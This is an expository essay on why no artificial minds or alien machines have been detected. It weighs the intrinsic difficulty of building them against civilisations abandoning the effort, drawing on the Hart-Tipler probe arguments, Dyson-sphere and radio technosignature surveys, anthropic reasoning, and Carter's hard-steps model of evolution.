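# Why no artificial minds have been seen among the stars: whether they are hard to create or civilisations give up first

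## The empty sky and two explanations for it

The Fermi paradox is that other civilisations have had many places and a long time in which to arise, yet we have seen no sign of them. It is named after the physicist Enrico Fermi, who asked his colleagues over lunch at Los Alamos in 1950 where everybody was. The Milky Way holds a few hundred billion stars, many of them much older than the Sun. Vidal, Fields and colleagues (2026), in *The Search for Technosignatures*, cite an estimate that three quarters of the stars in the Galaxy's habitable zone, the region best suited to complex life, are older than ours.

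The puzzle is harder to answer for machines than for living travellers. Machines need no air or food and could survive a voyage of ten thousand years, so a civilisation able to build them should be able to send them much further than it could go itself. Yet nobody has found a machine from elsewhere. Artificial minds may be intrinsically so hard to create that every attempt fails, or civilisations may be able to create them but stop or collapse before they finish. No founding text presents these two explanations together. They come from a debate that was first about colonists and only later about machines.

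### From colonists to machines

In *An Explanation for the Absence of Extraterrestrials on Earth*, the astronomer Hart (1975) started from the observation that no intelligent beings from space are on Earth now, which he called Fact A. He reasoned that if such beings existed in the Galaxy, they would eventually have achieved space travel and settled the Galaxy much as people have settled the Earth. Since they are not here, he concluded that they do not exist.

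Hart spent most of his paper trying to eliminate other explanations of Fact A. He argued first that the journey is not too hard. By his calculation, a fusion-powered ship that cruises at a tenth of the speed of light, and can brake at the far end, would set out with about nine times its own weight in fuel, which he thought modest. The travellers could spend the voyage in suspended animation, or leave the arrival to their descendants. He then argued that there has been enough time to reach us. If each colony sends out expeditions of its own, the settled region grows as a sphere. Settlers who didn't pause between trips would cross most of the Galaxy in 650,000 years, and pauses as long as the trips themselves would roughly double that. If the first travellers were still on their way, they would have to have set out within the last 2 million years, though the Galaxy is about 10 billion years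 old, some 5,000 times as long. Hart judged this too great a coincidence. He also considered that visitors might have come and left, but that would not explain why no others came and stayed.

Hart wrote about living settlers. In 1980 the physicist Frank Tipler replaced them with machines in his paper "Extraterrestrial Intelligent Beings Do Not Exist". The biologist Ornstein (1982), in *Extraterrestrial intelligence*, recognised that machines avoid both the fragility of living bodies and the effort of keeping them alive. Tipler's machine was a self-replicating probe, a spacecraft that builds copies of itself from local material at each star it reaches. The design drew on the mathematician John von Neumann's theory of a universal constructor, a machine that can build anything for which it has instructions, including itself.

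The senders pay for only a handful of self-replicating probes, enough to make sure that one succeeds in copying itself in another system. After that, the probes reach the other stars "with no further expense to the original species", as Tipler put it in a passage quoted on the spaceflight website Centauri Dreams. *More Recent Developments*, a chapter in a history of self-replicating machines, cites Tipler's remark that a probe can never become obsolete, because its owners can radio it the plans for newer devices after it arrives.

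The Galaxy is roughly 100,000 light-years across. A probe travelling at a tenth of the speed of light would cross it in a million years, and one at a hundredth of the speed of light would take 10 million, a thousandth of the Galaxy's age. Tipler allowed 300 million years for probes to spread through the whole Galaxy. The astronomer Jason Wright calculated, as Centauri Dreams reports, that even at the speed of the Voyager spacecraft a wave of probes would reach every star within 2 billion years. Breakdowns would slow the wave but not necessarily end it. According to *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025), it would continue as long as probes copied themselves faster than they failed.

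Machines also avoid some of the obstacles that could hold back a living species. In *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture*, Kipping (2026) distinguishes settlers who gradually occupy inviting worlds from probes that spread regardless of how inviting a world is. Settlers who skip poor planets may leave large regions empty, and the Sun could lie in one of them. A probe that needs only raw material has less reason to skip anything. Kipping then extends the argument beyond the Milky Way with a model based on how often a galaxy launches a wave of probes, how fast the wave travels, and how early in cosmic history the first one could start. With waves travelling at a tenth of the speed of light and starting 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang, half the universe would be full by now if about one galaxy in a million had ever launched one. Waves in the model never stop, so its limit on the number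 of expanding civilisations applies mainly to those that would keep expanding indefinitely.

The astronomers Carl Sagan and William Newman called Tipler's conclusion solipsistic in 1983 because it made humanity the one exception in the Galaxy. Vidal and colleagues say the inference that we are alone is flawed because people have barely begun to search systematically for probes or traces of visits. That is a fair objection to the conclusion, but it does not change the travel times. Unless probes are already here and nobody has noticed, something other than a lack of time has kept them away.

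In the 1990s the economist Robin Hanson coined the term "Great Filter" for whatever step or steps keep almost all lifeless matter from becoming a civilisation that spreads visibly through space. The candidates include the emergence of the first living cell, complex cells and tool-using intelligence, as well as whatever lies between present-day humanity and the stars. An empty sky shows that the steps taken together are very hard to pass, but not which of them are hard. The easier the early steps turn out to be, the more of the difficulty must lie ahead of us. On this reasoning, finding independent life on Mars would be bad news, because it would suggest that life starts easily. Both the explanation that artificial minds are hard to create and the explanation that civilisations give up on them place much of the Filter late, after a species has learned to do science.

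### Intelligence, sentience and what shows from a distance

"Artificial mind" can mean an intelligent machine or a sentient one. Intelligence is the ability to solve problems and reach goals. Sentience, here also called consciousness, is the capacity for felt experience, such as pain or the look of a colour. Artificial sentience is sentience in a built system, whatever its level of intelligence. It would include both a machine with the inner life of a mouse and a sentient superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds the best human minds at nearly every intellectual task.

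Astronomers search for other civilisations by looking for technosignatures, which are observable traces of technology. Examples include radio signals and the waste heat of a Dyson sphere, a hypothetical swarm of structures that captures much of a star's light and re-emits it as heat. Vidal and colleagues also include unintentional traces and traces whose makers died out long ago. All of these are effects of machines at work. A Dyson sphere would glow equally brightly in the infrared whether or not the machines running it were sentient, and a sentient machine that only thought, hidden under a mountain, would leave no technosignature.

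So the difficulty of creating sentience does not by itself explain why the sky is silent. Even if only living tissue can feel, unfeeling probes could mine asteroids and copy themselves across the Galaxy, and we would still have to ask where they are. The difficulty would explain the silence only if a machine able to do this work had to be sentient, or if the same obstacle blocked both feeling and high intelligence.

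Tipler assumed that self-replicating probes would have intelligence comparable to the human level, so they could be built only after AI of that level existed. *Self-replicating probes are imminent* (Ellery, 2022) discusses 3D-printed motors and circuits made from the kinds of material found in asteroids, and argues that humans are already developing the technology. If probes need good manufacturing and only modest intelligence, then even a proof that human-level AI is impossible would leave much of the silence unexplained. Hart's settlers did not need artificial minds at all. Anyone who explains the silence by the difficulty of building such minds therefore also has to claim that living things seldom travel between stars without them.

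### Where the chain could break

Four things must happen before anyone on Earth can see an artificial mind at work. A civilisation must arise, it must be able to build such a machine, it must finish the project, and the result must have effects large enough and early enough for us to notice. We will see nothing only if every civilisation within range fails at one of these steps, though they need not all fail at the same one.

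If intrinsic difficulty is the explanation, the second link breaks because artificial sentience is too hard to create. Even a civilisation that stayed rich, peaceful and determined for a million years would fail. If abandonment is the explanation, the third link breaks because civilisations that could finish their AI projects either collapse first or choose to stop.

A civilisation that chooses to stop trying to create artificial minds could still resume, so it has to keep choosing not to. Sagan and Newman offered a motive for such restraint. According to *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026), they warned that unconstrained probes could become a dangerous infection of the Galaxy, and argued that advanced civilisations may avoid building them. A collapse requires no such decision, but it has to come before the civilisation's machines can maintain and copy themselves,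 because after that they may carry on without it. The paper puts its threshold at that point, where a civilisation has survived long enough to have industry in space that AI can run by itself.

The line between difficulty and abandonment is not perfectly sharp. If artificial sentience took 10,000 years of research and civilisations usually lasted 1,000, their failure would count as abandonment on the definition above, since a longer-lived civilisation would have succeeded. But they would also have failed partly because the task was so difficult.

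Hart had already considered earlier versions of both forms of abandonment, among what he called sociological explanations. In his "Contemplation Hypothesis", advanced civilisations devote themselves to spiritual matters and ignore space. In his "Self-destruction Hypothesis", they die in nuclear war soon after they discover atomic energy. He rejected both because neither could plausibly apply to every civilisation. A lack of interest might explain why the inhabitants of one planet stayed home in 600,000 BC, but not why their descendants did the same a thousand years later, or why nobody came from any other planet. He allowed that one or two civilisations might have destroyed themselves, but found it implausible that all of 10,000 had. Kipping raises the same concern, citing Wright and others who call the reliance on universal behaviour the "monocultural fallacy".

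The objection is stronger against choice than against collapse, because a ban that lasts 50,000 years and then lapses has failed, whereas a collapse that leaves no survivors has to happen only once per civilisation. Such collapses could be nearly universal without any agreement between cultures if the same research that leads to artificial minds also tends to destroy the researchers. The objection does not apply to intrinsic difficulty, since physics is the same around every star, but anyone proposing that explanation must still say what the obstacle is. Hart's argument also depends on his figure of 10,000 civilisations. If the Galaxy has only ever had three, their failures need much less explanation.

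Taken to its limit, that last possibility is a rival to both explanations. If almost no civilisations exist, the first link breaks, and nobody was ever in a position to find artificial minds difficult or to give them up. The other rival breaks the fourth link, with machines that exist but go unseen because they are small, quiet or somewhere nobody has looked. Ellery, who accepts the Hart-Tipler argument, concedes that nobody has mapped the Solar System finely enough to exclude undetected probes.

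### Reasoning from one's own position

Some of the evidence about the sky comes through a selection effect, a bias that arises because only certain situations contain anyone to observe them. *Cars in the next lane really do go faster* (Bostrom, 2001) gives an everyday example. Drivers often feel that the other lane is moving faster, and they are usually right, because cars are packed more closely in slow lanes, so at any moment most drivers are in one. A driver who reasons this way is using the self-sampling assumption (SSA), under which you reason as if you were a random member of all the observers who actually exist in your reference class, the group you count yourself among (here, drivers on that road). The self-indication assumption (SIA) also treats your existence as evidence for hypotheses on which more observers exist. If you knew only that you were a driver, and wondered whether the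 road carried a hundred cars or a thousand, SIA would favour the thousand by ten to one, while SSA would favour neither.

Hart's Fact A is open to this kind of bias, because nobody would be here to notice if machines had taken the Earth apart a billion years ago. Kipping's model assumes that regions taken over by machines no longer hold observers like us. He concludes that under SSA, our existence in an untouched region gives us almost no evidence about whether the universe is nearly empty or nearly full. Under SIA, the model favours a universe about 63 per cent full, where civilisations arise often and still have room to do so. But that figure depends on the assumption that observers become more common in proportion to machine launches. If artificial minds are very hard to create, or if civilisations reliably give up on them, there could be many observers and hardly any launches.

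## What telescopes have ruled out

A superintelligence would be visible from another star only through what it built or sent out. An informal estimate from October 2017 therefore works out how many civilisations can have created one, given that astronomers have found no megastructures (artificial objects on the scale of a Dyson sphere). The estimate needs correcting in several places, but its steps are simple enough to redo with better numbers.

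### An estimate from missing megastructures

The estimate rests on four assumptions:

- Advanced civilisations are common.
- A civilisation develops superintelligence before it can travel between stars or build megastructures.
- Superintelligence soon makes interstellar travel or megastructures possible.
- A civilisation can control its superintelligence and does not destroy itself by creating one.

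Suppose the Galaxy has 400 billion stars and 40 billion habitable planets, each orbiting a different star. If each of those planets produced a civilisation that created a superintelligence and built one Dyson sphere, a tenth of all stars would have a sphere. The actual figure is estimated at less than one star in a million. The Galaxy would then hold fewer than 400,000 Dyson spheres, or fewer than one for every 100,000 habitable planets.

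All four assumptions could be true even if we see no Dyson spheres, contrary to the estimate's conclusion that at least one must be false. Under these assumptions, superintelligence comes before starships, but no civilisation has to achieve it. If artificial minds were impossible to build, or if every civilisation gave up on them, there would be no superintelligence to control or to build with. And if civilisations could make Dyson spheres without superintelligence, we should expect to see more of them. The estimate limits only how often a habitable planet leads to a Dyson sphere, whatever the reason for failure.

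It also considers a single civilisation that expands. Each colony takes a million years to establish itself, build a Dyson sphere and found a daughter colony, so the number of colonies doubles every million years. The number first exceeds the 400,000 allowed after 19 doublings, when it reaches 524,288. Nineteen million years is well under 1 per cent of the age of the Galaxy, so one civilisation that started early would be enough to break the limit.

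But these colonies would lie close together. If each one settled the nearest free star, 400,000 of them would fit in a sphere about 400 light-years in radius, at the density of stars near the Sun. A survey of the Sun's surroundings would miss such a cluster almost anywhere else in the Galaxy. An expansion could therefore easily escape notice if it stopped at a few hundred thousand stars, although one that never stopped would eventually reach us.

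### How many stars the limit rests on

The weakest input to the estimate is the limit of one star in a million with a megastructure. It drew on the Kepler space telescope, which had monitored about 150,000 stars for dips in brightness and found no megastructure. If one star in 50,000 had a structure that Kepler could detect, the sample should have included about three, and the chance of finding none would be 5 per cent. Kepler's sample therefore supports a limit of roughly one in 50,000. The estimate reached one in a million by also counting stars that astronomers had observed with less sensitive telescopes. Kepler's search would have missed a swarm of many small collectors, which would dim its star evenly and cause no dips.

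The infrared glow of waste heat is harder to avoid. Suazo, Zackrisson and colleagues (2022), in *Project Hephaistos I. Upper limits on partial Dyson spheres*, combined visible-light data from the Gaia satellite with infrared data from WISE, a space telescope that mapped the whole sky. They calculated how a Dyson sphere would change a star's colour and brightness, then counted the stars consistent with one. Their nearest sample had 265,724 stars within about 330 light-years. The table gives their results for spheres at 300 kelvin, roughly room temperature, and what they would allow if the whole Galaxy were like our neighbourhood.

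| Share of starlight captured | Stars that could have such a sphere | Spheres allowed in the Galaxy | Habitable planets per sphere |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 in 55,000 | 7 million | 5,600 |
| 50% | 1 in 5,300 | 76 million | 530 |
| 10% | 1 in 150 | 2.6 billion | 15 |

These upper limits are loose because they include every lookalike as a possible sphere. Only five objects matched a sphere that captures 90 per cent of its star's light, and all five are probably young stars wrapped in dust, further away than their catalogue distances suggest. Even without those five, a sample of this size supports a limit of only about one in 90,000. The limits are weaker for a sample of about 290 million stars out to 16,000 light-years, because many of the stars are too faint for WISE and there are more dusty lookalikes. In that sample, 16 per cent of stars could have a sphere that captures a tenth of their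 light.

The main conclusion of the 2017 estimate still holds in a weaker form. If every habitable planet led to one lasting Dyson sphere, a tenth of the stars around us would have one. Near the Sun, even the loosest limit in the table is a fifteenth of that.

### Seven candidates

To support a limit of one in a million, astronomers would need to find no Dyson spheres among about 3 million stars. In *Project Hephaistos*, Suazo, Zackrisson and colleagues (2024) started with 5 million stars within about 1,000 light-years, this time looking for individual candidates. They kept the roughly 320,000 stars that WISE had detected at both of its longest wavelengths and compared each with 220,745 models of a star with a partial Dyson sphere. About 11,000 stars fitted a model well. A neural network removed stars in dusty nebulae, and further checks removed variable or young stars, noisy measurements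 and images in which two objects overlapped. Seven stars remained, all red dwarfs, which are small and cool and make up most of the stars in the Galaxy.

The excess infrared light seems to come from galaxies far behind the stars. WISE blurs together objects less than about 6 arcseconds apart at one of the two wavelengths and 12 at the other (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree). The team labelled its candidates A to G. *High-resolution imaging of the radio source associated with Project Hephaistos* (2025) reports that a radio source about 5 arcseconds from candidate G is the active core of a distant galaxy. In *Archival Diagnostics for Potential Background Contaminants of Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere Candidates*, Ren, Garrett and colleagues (2026) checked whether the infrared glow of each of the other candidates was centred on its star. They found strong evidence of a background object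 for B and C and suggestive evidence for A, but no obvious sign of one for D, E or F.

Zackrisson, Bik and colleagues (2026), in *Project Hephaistos*, then examined D and E with the much sharper James Webb Space Telescope. Each star has a galaxy about 1 arcsecond from it on the sky. At a wavelength of 15 micrometres, star D supplies about 2 per cent of the combined light and star E about 10 per cent. A Dyson sphere at the temperature first inferred would be too close to its star for even Webb to separate the two, so the second source cannot be one. D and E had both looked clean in the archival check, so the lack of warning signs for F is only weak evidence in its favour. Korn, Suazo and colleagues (2026), in *Project Hephaistos*, found that all seven stars have the properties of ordinary red dwarfs, as do three more that were left off the original list because their infrared signals were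 too noisy.

The 2024 team estimated that about 12 stars in a million have a suitable galaxy within 3.25 arcseconds. It expected galaxies to interfere in only two or three cases because it applied this rate only to stars that WISE had detected at the two longest wavelengths. But a star might be in that group only because a galaxy behind it supplied the infrared light. Applied to all 5 million stars, the rate gives about 60 cases, as Zackrisson and colleagues point out, although the other checks would have removed many of these.

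This search has found no Dyson spheres, but that doesn't show that fewer than one star in a million has one, because the filters could have rejected real spheres along with the lookalikes. Suazo and colleagues chose their cut-off for a good fit partly to keep the list short enough to follow up, so it would have excluded a sphere that differed somewhat from their models. The limit may well be close to one in a million for large, warm spheres near the Sun, but that depends on how many real ones the filters would have let through.

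### Other galaxies

Searches beyond the Milky Way avoid the selection effect that weakens Hart's Fact A, because machines that took over a galaxy 100 million light-years away would not have stopped us from existing.

Griffith, Wright and colleagues (2015), in *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies*, used WISE to look for galaxies in which a civilisation captures much of the starlight. They selected red, visibly extended sources, inspected the images to remove artefacts, and calculated how much waste heat each galaxy could contain if it held only old stars and alien machinery. This method overstates any artificial heat, because real galaxies also contain dust warmed by young stars. They estimated that the search covered about 100,000 galaxies, by counting those large enough on the sky to have entered the sample, whereas the largest earlier search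 of this kind covered 163.

None of the galaxies turns more than 85 per cent of its starlight into waste heat. Fifty could be turning more than half of it into waste heat. Griffith and colleagues thought these were natural galaxies forming stars at an extraordinary rate, but had not yet checked each one. The limits are looser for a civilisation that gets its energy from a source other than starlight. The search rules out such a civilisation only if its energy supply is more than 5.7 times the power of its galaxy's starlight.

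This test could easily miss a galaxy with a complete Dyson sphere around every tenth star, as the 2017 estimate would predict, because such a galaxy would convert only about a tenth of its starlight into heat. The result matters more for Hart's argument that a civilisation which starts to spread will soon fill its galaxy. If such civilisations also capture nearly all the starlight, fewer than about one galaxy in 33,000 can contain one. The result also counts against the half-full universe in Kipping's model, unless the machines use only a modest share of the light or the full regions happen to be far from us.

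### Radio transmitters

Most radio searches look for signals confined to a very narrow range of frequencies, because no known natural source produces them. A telescope pointed at one star also picks up the many others behind it. In *Simulating the Stellar Bycatch*, Mason, Garrett and Siemion (2025) used a model of the Galaxy to estimate how many stars an earlier survey of 1,327 target stars had covered. For 1,229 of the survey's pointings, the model gives about 6.2 million stars. They conclude that at most one stellar system in 100,000 within about 8,000 light-years has a powerful narrowband transmitter that is on nearly all the time at the frequencies searched. This limit applies to transmitters at least 5,000 times as strong as the paper's reference value for the Arecibo radio telescope's transmitter.

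Human transmissions increasingly spread their power over many frequencies, and a search for narrow signals would miss them. *A Wideband Technosignature Search of 210,191 Nearby Main-sequence Stars* (Croft, 2026) searched for broadband emission in a radio survey that ran from 2017 to 2026. Fifty-one stars within about 330 light-years coincided with a radio source. All but one were known natural emitters, and the remaining source turned out not to be at the star's position. Flares can imitate a transmitter, so a detection of any strength would have counted for only about 33,000 of the stars. Among these, fewer than one in 6,000 has a steady transmitter stronger than a billion watts per hertz.

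For a typical star, Croft could have detected signals down to 400 million watts per hertz. The Earth's combined radio leakage is about 400 watts per hertz, a million times less, so a planet just like ours around one of these stars would not have shown up. A civilisation that transmitted at Croft's limit across the whole band, equally in all directions, would need nearly five times as much power as all the sunlight that falls on the Earth. A beam aimed at us would need less.

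### Probes in the Solar System

Tipler's argument depends mainly on the absence of probes in the Solar System, which has been searched little. According to *A Cost-Effective Search for Extraterrestrial Probes in the Solar System* (2025), Freitas and Valdes looked for probes near the Earth with optical telescopes in the early 1980s and found none, but few others have searched since, partly because the work often requires expensive space missions. The paper recommends looking for glints of sunlight from artificial surfaces at or beyond geosynchronous orbit, where there is less risk of mistaking a secret human satellite for an alien probe.

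A small probe could sit in many places in the Solar System. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* lists orbits around the Earth and the Moon, the points where their combined gravity would help hold an object in place, and positions near asteroids that share the Earth's path around the Sun. It favours searching beneath the surface of the Moon, which stays undisturbed for aeons and which only a species with some technology can reach. Corbet (2025) notes in *A Less Terrifying Universe?* that there has been little direct searching even on the surfaces of the Moon and Mars. The best-known candidate is 'Oumuamua, an interstellar object that passed through the Solar System in 2017. The astronomer Avi Loeb has suggested that it could be artificial, but other astronomers dispute this.

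We can be fairly confident that nobody has dismantled the planets of our solar system. But a car-sized probe that arrived 100 million years ago, and then stopped working or stopped copying itself, could still be here.

### Small, cold or short-lived machinery

Suazo and colleagues could set no useful limit on structures that capture less than 1 per cent of a star's light. One per cent of the Sun's output is more than 100 billion times the power that humanity uses, so a civilisation could use billions of times as much power as we do and still stay below that threshold. Civilisations also may not keep growing. If human power use rose by 1 per cent a year, it would match all the sunlight reaching the Earth in about 900 years, but Corbet points out that energy use per person in the United States has been falling since 1979. Civilisations may also travel between the stars long before they build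 megastructures. Griffith and colleagues observe that our most distant spacecraft would have to travel a few thousand times as far as they have so far to reach the nearest star, whereas our solar panels would have to cover about 10<sup>17</sup> times their present area to enclose the Sun.

These searches would also miss a Dyson sphere colder than 100 kelvin, because it would give off most of its heat at wavelengths too long for WISE. A closed shell around the Sun would be that cold at about 15 times the Earth's distance, between the orbits of Saturn and Uranus. A sphere that hid its star completely would also be missing from these samples, because Gaia could not see the star. Searches with IRAS, an older infrared satellite, did cover complete spheres. Carrigan concluded in 2009 that fewer than one in 10,000 of the satellite's 250,000 sources could be one.

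The lifetime of a Dyson sphere makes the largest difference. The 2017 estimate treats the spheres as permanent, but a survey can find only those that existed when the light we now see left them. If every one of the 40 billion habitable planets had produced a Dyson sphere in the last 10 billion years, and each sphere lasted 10,000 years, about 40,000 would exist at any moment, or one for every 10 million stars. Even a firm limit of one in a million would not rule that out. Finding no Dyson spheres is therefore compatible with a Galaxy in which civilisations routinely build them and then collapse, as long as the machines do not outlast their makers.

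These surveys cannot distinguish sentient machines from non-sentient ones, since a Dyson sphere would look the same either way. Sentient machines also might not need much power. A human brain runs on about 20 watts. If machine minds were as efficient, 10 billion of them would need 200 gigawatts, which is around a hundredth of what humanity uses now and far too little for any of these surveys to detect.

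## Whether evolution shows that machine intelligence is hard to build

Telescope observations can put an upper limit on the number of large machines operating near us, but they cannot show why there are so few. If this is because machine intelligence is intrinsically hard to build, we should find signs of that difficulty on Earth, the only planet where we know that intelligence has evolved and that engineers have tried to build it.

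### What blind evolution achieved

Natural selection produced human intelligence without planning, so engineers, who can plan, should be able to produce it too. The roboticist Hans Moravec made this argument in 1976 and drew a comparison with flight, since birds, bats and insects showed that things heavier than air could fly long before anyone built an aeroplane. The philosopher David Chalmers set out the argument as formal premises in 2010.

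*How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) describes two versions of the argument that engineers can create human-level intelligence because evolution did. In the first, evolution's success shows that the problem is not extremely difficult, so engineers will solve it by some method. In the second, engineers rerun evolution on fast computers until human-level intelligence appears. Both versions assume that because evolution produced human intelligence, it was not very hard for evolution to do so.

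The first version also requires a reason to think that engineers can match evolution, and biology cannot provide one. Shulman and Bostrom point out that anyone confident enough in AI researchers would not need the argument from evolution. The second version works only if enough computing power is available, and Shulman and Bostrom tried to estimate how much that would be.

"How Hard Is Artificial Intelligence?" estimates the computing power needed to simulate the evolution of nervous systems. It starts with the world's 10<sup>19</sup> insects, gives each the 100,000 neurons of a fruit fly, and multiplies by ten to cover all other animals, for a total of 10<sup>25</sup> neurons alive at any moment. Simulating one neuron in real time takes from about one operation per second in a very abstract model to about 10<sup>10</sup> in a highly detailed one. To fit a billion years of evolution into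 one year, the simulation must also run a billion times faster than real time. The paper's estimate is 10<sup>31</sup> to 10<sup>44</sup> operations per second, although the figures it lists multiply to about 10<sup>34</sup> at the low end. The fastest supercomputer of the time managed 10<sup>16</sup>. The power of ordinary computers was growing tenfold every 6.7 years, which would multiply it by only about 10<sup>15</sup> in a century.

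An engineer simulating evolution could avoid much of its waste. Most natural selection acts on traits such as resistance to parasites, and it often selects against intelligence, because large brains use a lot of energy and mature slowly. But Shulman and Bostrom could not say whether greater efficiency would cut the computation needed by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude (factors of ten), and they doubted that it would be enough to make the simulation feasible. Far more computation would be needed if intelligence evolved on Earth only by luck, since engineers might then have to simulate a vast number of planets to produce it once.

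### How lucky evolution was

Whether human-level intelligence evolves on most planets with life or on only one in 10<sup>1000</sup>, everyone who evolves and wonders how often this happens will find that it happened on their own planet. This selection effect threatens the assumption that both versions of the argument share.

Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), with evolved intelligent beings as the reference class, our existence is not evidence about whether intelligence evolves easily or rarely, because all such beings would find themselves on a planet where it evolved. SSA does let us learn from traits that observers could exist without, such as echolocation, which is Shulman and Bostrom's example. If echolocation exists on either 1 per cent of planets with observers or all of them, and both possibilities seemed equally likely beforehand, finding bats on Earth makes the second 100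 times as likely as the first.

Under SIA, our existence is strong evidence for easy evolution, which would produce 10<sup>1000</sup> times more planets with observers like us than hard evolution would. Even if all the other evidence favoured hard evolution by a trillion trillion to one, a follower of SIA should still bet ten billion dollars against a cent that evolution is not that hard. Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that many people will object to drawing such a strong conclusion about biology from almost no biological evidence.

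SIA gives less reason to expect powerful machines. If observers like us are common and the sky is still empty, whatever stops civilisations from spreading must usually come after intelligence has evolved. The researcher Katja Grace argued in 2010 that this should make us less confident that AI capable of interstellar travel will appear, since such AI could cross the distances more easily than living travellers. Shulman and Bostrom think another consequence of SIA outweighs this one. If simulated brains could be conscious, advanced civilisations might run enormous numbers of simulated people with experiences like ours. Under SIA, this would make it more likely that we are among them, and so more likely that advanced AI is feasible. Anyone who finds that step too speculative is left with Grace's argument, which supports difficulty and abandonment equally, because either would keep such machines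 from appearing.

### Clever animals

Observers must have intelligent ancestors, but the other species on their planet need not be intelligent. Other clever animals are therefore evidence of how easily intelligence evolves, even under SSA, if they became clever independently of us. *The Octopus, the Dolphin and Us* warns against using the great apes as evidence because they share most of our evolutionary history, and so would have inherited most of any luck that our ancestors had.

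Octopuses are more useful evidence because our last common ancestor with them, which lived at least 560 million years ago, was a tiny wormlike creature with a very primitive nervous system. Octopuses have since evolved good memories, visual communication and the use of tools. Crows, whose line separated from ours about 300 million years ago, make tools. One crow, without training, bent a straight wire into a hook and used it to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that evolving brains as capable as a crow's from the first nervous systems was probably not enormously difficult.

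There could still have been obstacles before the common ancestor of crows, octopuses and people, or after animals reached a crow's level of intelligence. Nervous systems may have been an extraordinary stroke of luck that all three inherited. Eyes, for example, evolved many times in different forms, but they all use light-sensitive proteins that were already present in the animals' common ancestor. A crow's brain may also work in a way that could never develop into a human-level one, just as a chess program can beat any person at chess but do little else.

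The last stretch of evolution towards human-level intelligence may be easy even though no other living species has completed it. People have driven many species to extinction and now firmly hold the role of dominant tool-user. If the first species to reach this level usually prevents others from following, most civilisations will see no other species at their level on their planet, even where the last stretch is easy.

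### Carter's hard steps

The dates of events in the Earth's history provide another clue. In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter noticed that humans had taken roughly as long to appear as the Earth had left to support them. He saw no connection between the speed of evolution and the lifetime of the Sun, so it would be a coincidence if intelligence usually took about as long to evolve as stars last. If it usually evolved much faster, we should expect to find ourselves on a younger planet. Carter therefore concluded that it usually takes far longer than a planet remains habitable. Observers would then appear only on rare, lucky planets, and would tend to appear late in the time available.

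In this model, evolution has to pass a series of hard steps, each usually taking longer than the planet remains habitable. In *Five or six step scenario for evolution?*, Carter (2007) compares a hard step to throwing two sixes in a row with time for only a dozen throws.

Suppose planets are habitable for 6 billion years, and intelligence requires two steps in a fixed order, each taking 60 billion years on average. About one planet in 10 will complete the first step in time, and about one in 200 will complete both. On the planets that complete both, the first step happens after 2 billion years on average and the second after 4 billion, which leaves 2 billion. If each step took 100 times as long on average, only one planet in 2 million would complete both, but the average dates on those planets would hardly change, because both steps would still have to fit into the same 6 billion years.

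The dates are therefore evidence of how many hard steps there were, but not of how hard they were. With *n* steps, intelligence appears on average after a fraction *n*/(*n* + 1) of the habitable period, and the time left is about as long as the average gap between steps. Dividing the time taken by the time left gives an estimate of *n*. If the Earth has been habitable for 4.4 billion years and has 1 billion left, the estimate is four or five. Carter settled on five, or six if life began on Mars. In *Substantial extension of the lifetime of the terrestrial biosphere*, Graham, Halevy and Abbot (2024) calculate that land plants could survive for up to 1.86 billion more years, which reduces the estimate to between two and three. They add that intelligent life could be extremely rare even with a single hard step, since there is no limit to how improbable that step might be.

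The timing of evolution's hard steps matters most for machine intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom infer from the model that at most one is likely to have occurred in the 6 million years since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees. Hundreds of lucky breaks in the recent evolution of the brain would not fit that timing. If most of the luck came earlier, in the origin of life or of complex cells, it hardly matters to engineers, who can run their machines on electricity and don't have to reinvent the cell.

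The model cannot detect some obstacles, however. *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (2021) distinguishes steps that evolution can keep attempting from "try-once" steps, which succeed or fail immediately, with no second attempt. Suppose that nervous systems evolve quickly on most planets, but that the first kind to appear takes over and can rarely be scaled up to human level. Most planets would then never evolve human-level intelligence. On the few that did, the steps would have occurred at the same dates as if there had been no obstacle, so Carter's method would not detect it.

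### Waiting for oxygen

Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024) propose in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* that there may have been no hard steps. They examine the five most popular candidates: the origin of life, photosynthesis that releases oxygen, complex cells, animals and humans. Each seems to have happened only once, which is the main reason for thinking it improbable.

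An event can look unique for other reasons. More than a billion years ago, a complex cell took in a photosynthetic bacterium and gave rise to algae and plants. Biologists widely treated this as a one-off until they recognised that an amoeba called *Paulinella* did much the same within the last 140 million years. Only three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella* are known. If they had lived and died out a billion years ago, we would probably not know that this had happened twice. The first organisms to make a breakthrough may also prevent others from repeating it. Early oxygen producers, for example, could have outcompeted any rivals that had not yet perfected the chemistry.

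Mills and colleagues attribute our late arrival to the slow rise of oxygen. People can live permanently only with at least 53 to 59 per cent of the oxygen in today's sea-level air, and open fires need about 88 per cent. The atmosphere has reliably met these requirements for only about the last 400 million years, or 9 per cent of the Earth's history. Measured from then, humans appeared fairly quickly. Carter had assumed that nothing on Earth would delay evolution for billions of years, but the slow rise of oxygen may have done so. Mills and colleagues do not claim to have refuted his model. They suggest testing their own by studying the atmospheres of other Earth-like planets. If they are right, oxygen should be common on the older ones.

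Hanson (2025), in *Life Without Hard Steps?*, accepts that any one of the steps might have had to wait for the right conditions. He objects that this doesn't explain why the steps are roughly evenly spaced, or why the typical gap is about as long as the time the Earth has left. But the match is loose enough that chance could account for much of it. The gaps between the five candidate steps range from about 0.5 to 1.4 billion years, and estimates of the time left range from about 1 to 1.9 billion.

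Hanson's other objection is that the sky looks empty, so if there were no hard steps before us, most of the Great Filter must still lie ahead. He thinks we face only short delays and try-once steps rather than another long search, because he expects that if we do expand, we will start within far less than a million years. A collapse that permanently ended a civilisation would be a failed try-once step. Building machine intelligence could also be a try-once step if everything depended on a single attempt, but engineers who survive a failed design can normally try another.

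### A plateau for every civilisation

Technology might also stop advancing before any civilisation can build machine intelligence. Corbet looks for the least dramatic explanation of the Fermi paradox, an approach he calls "radical mundanity". He assumes that the Galaxy has a modest number of civilisations and that the technology of all of them levels off somewhat above ours, without another leap as large as the discovery of electricity.

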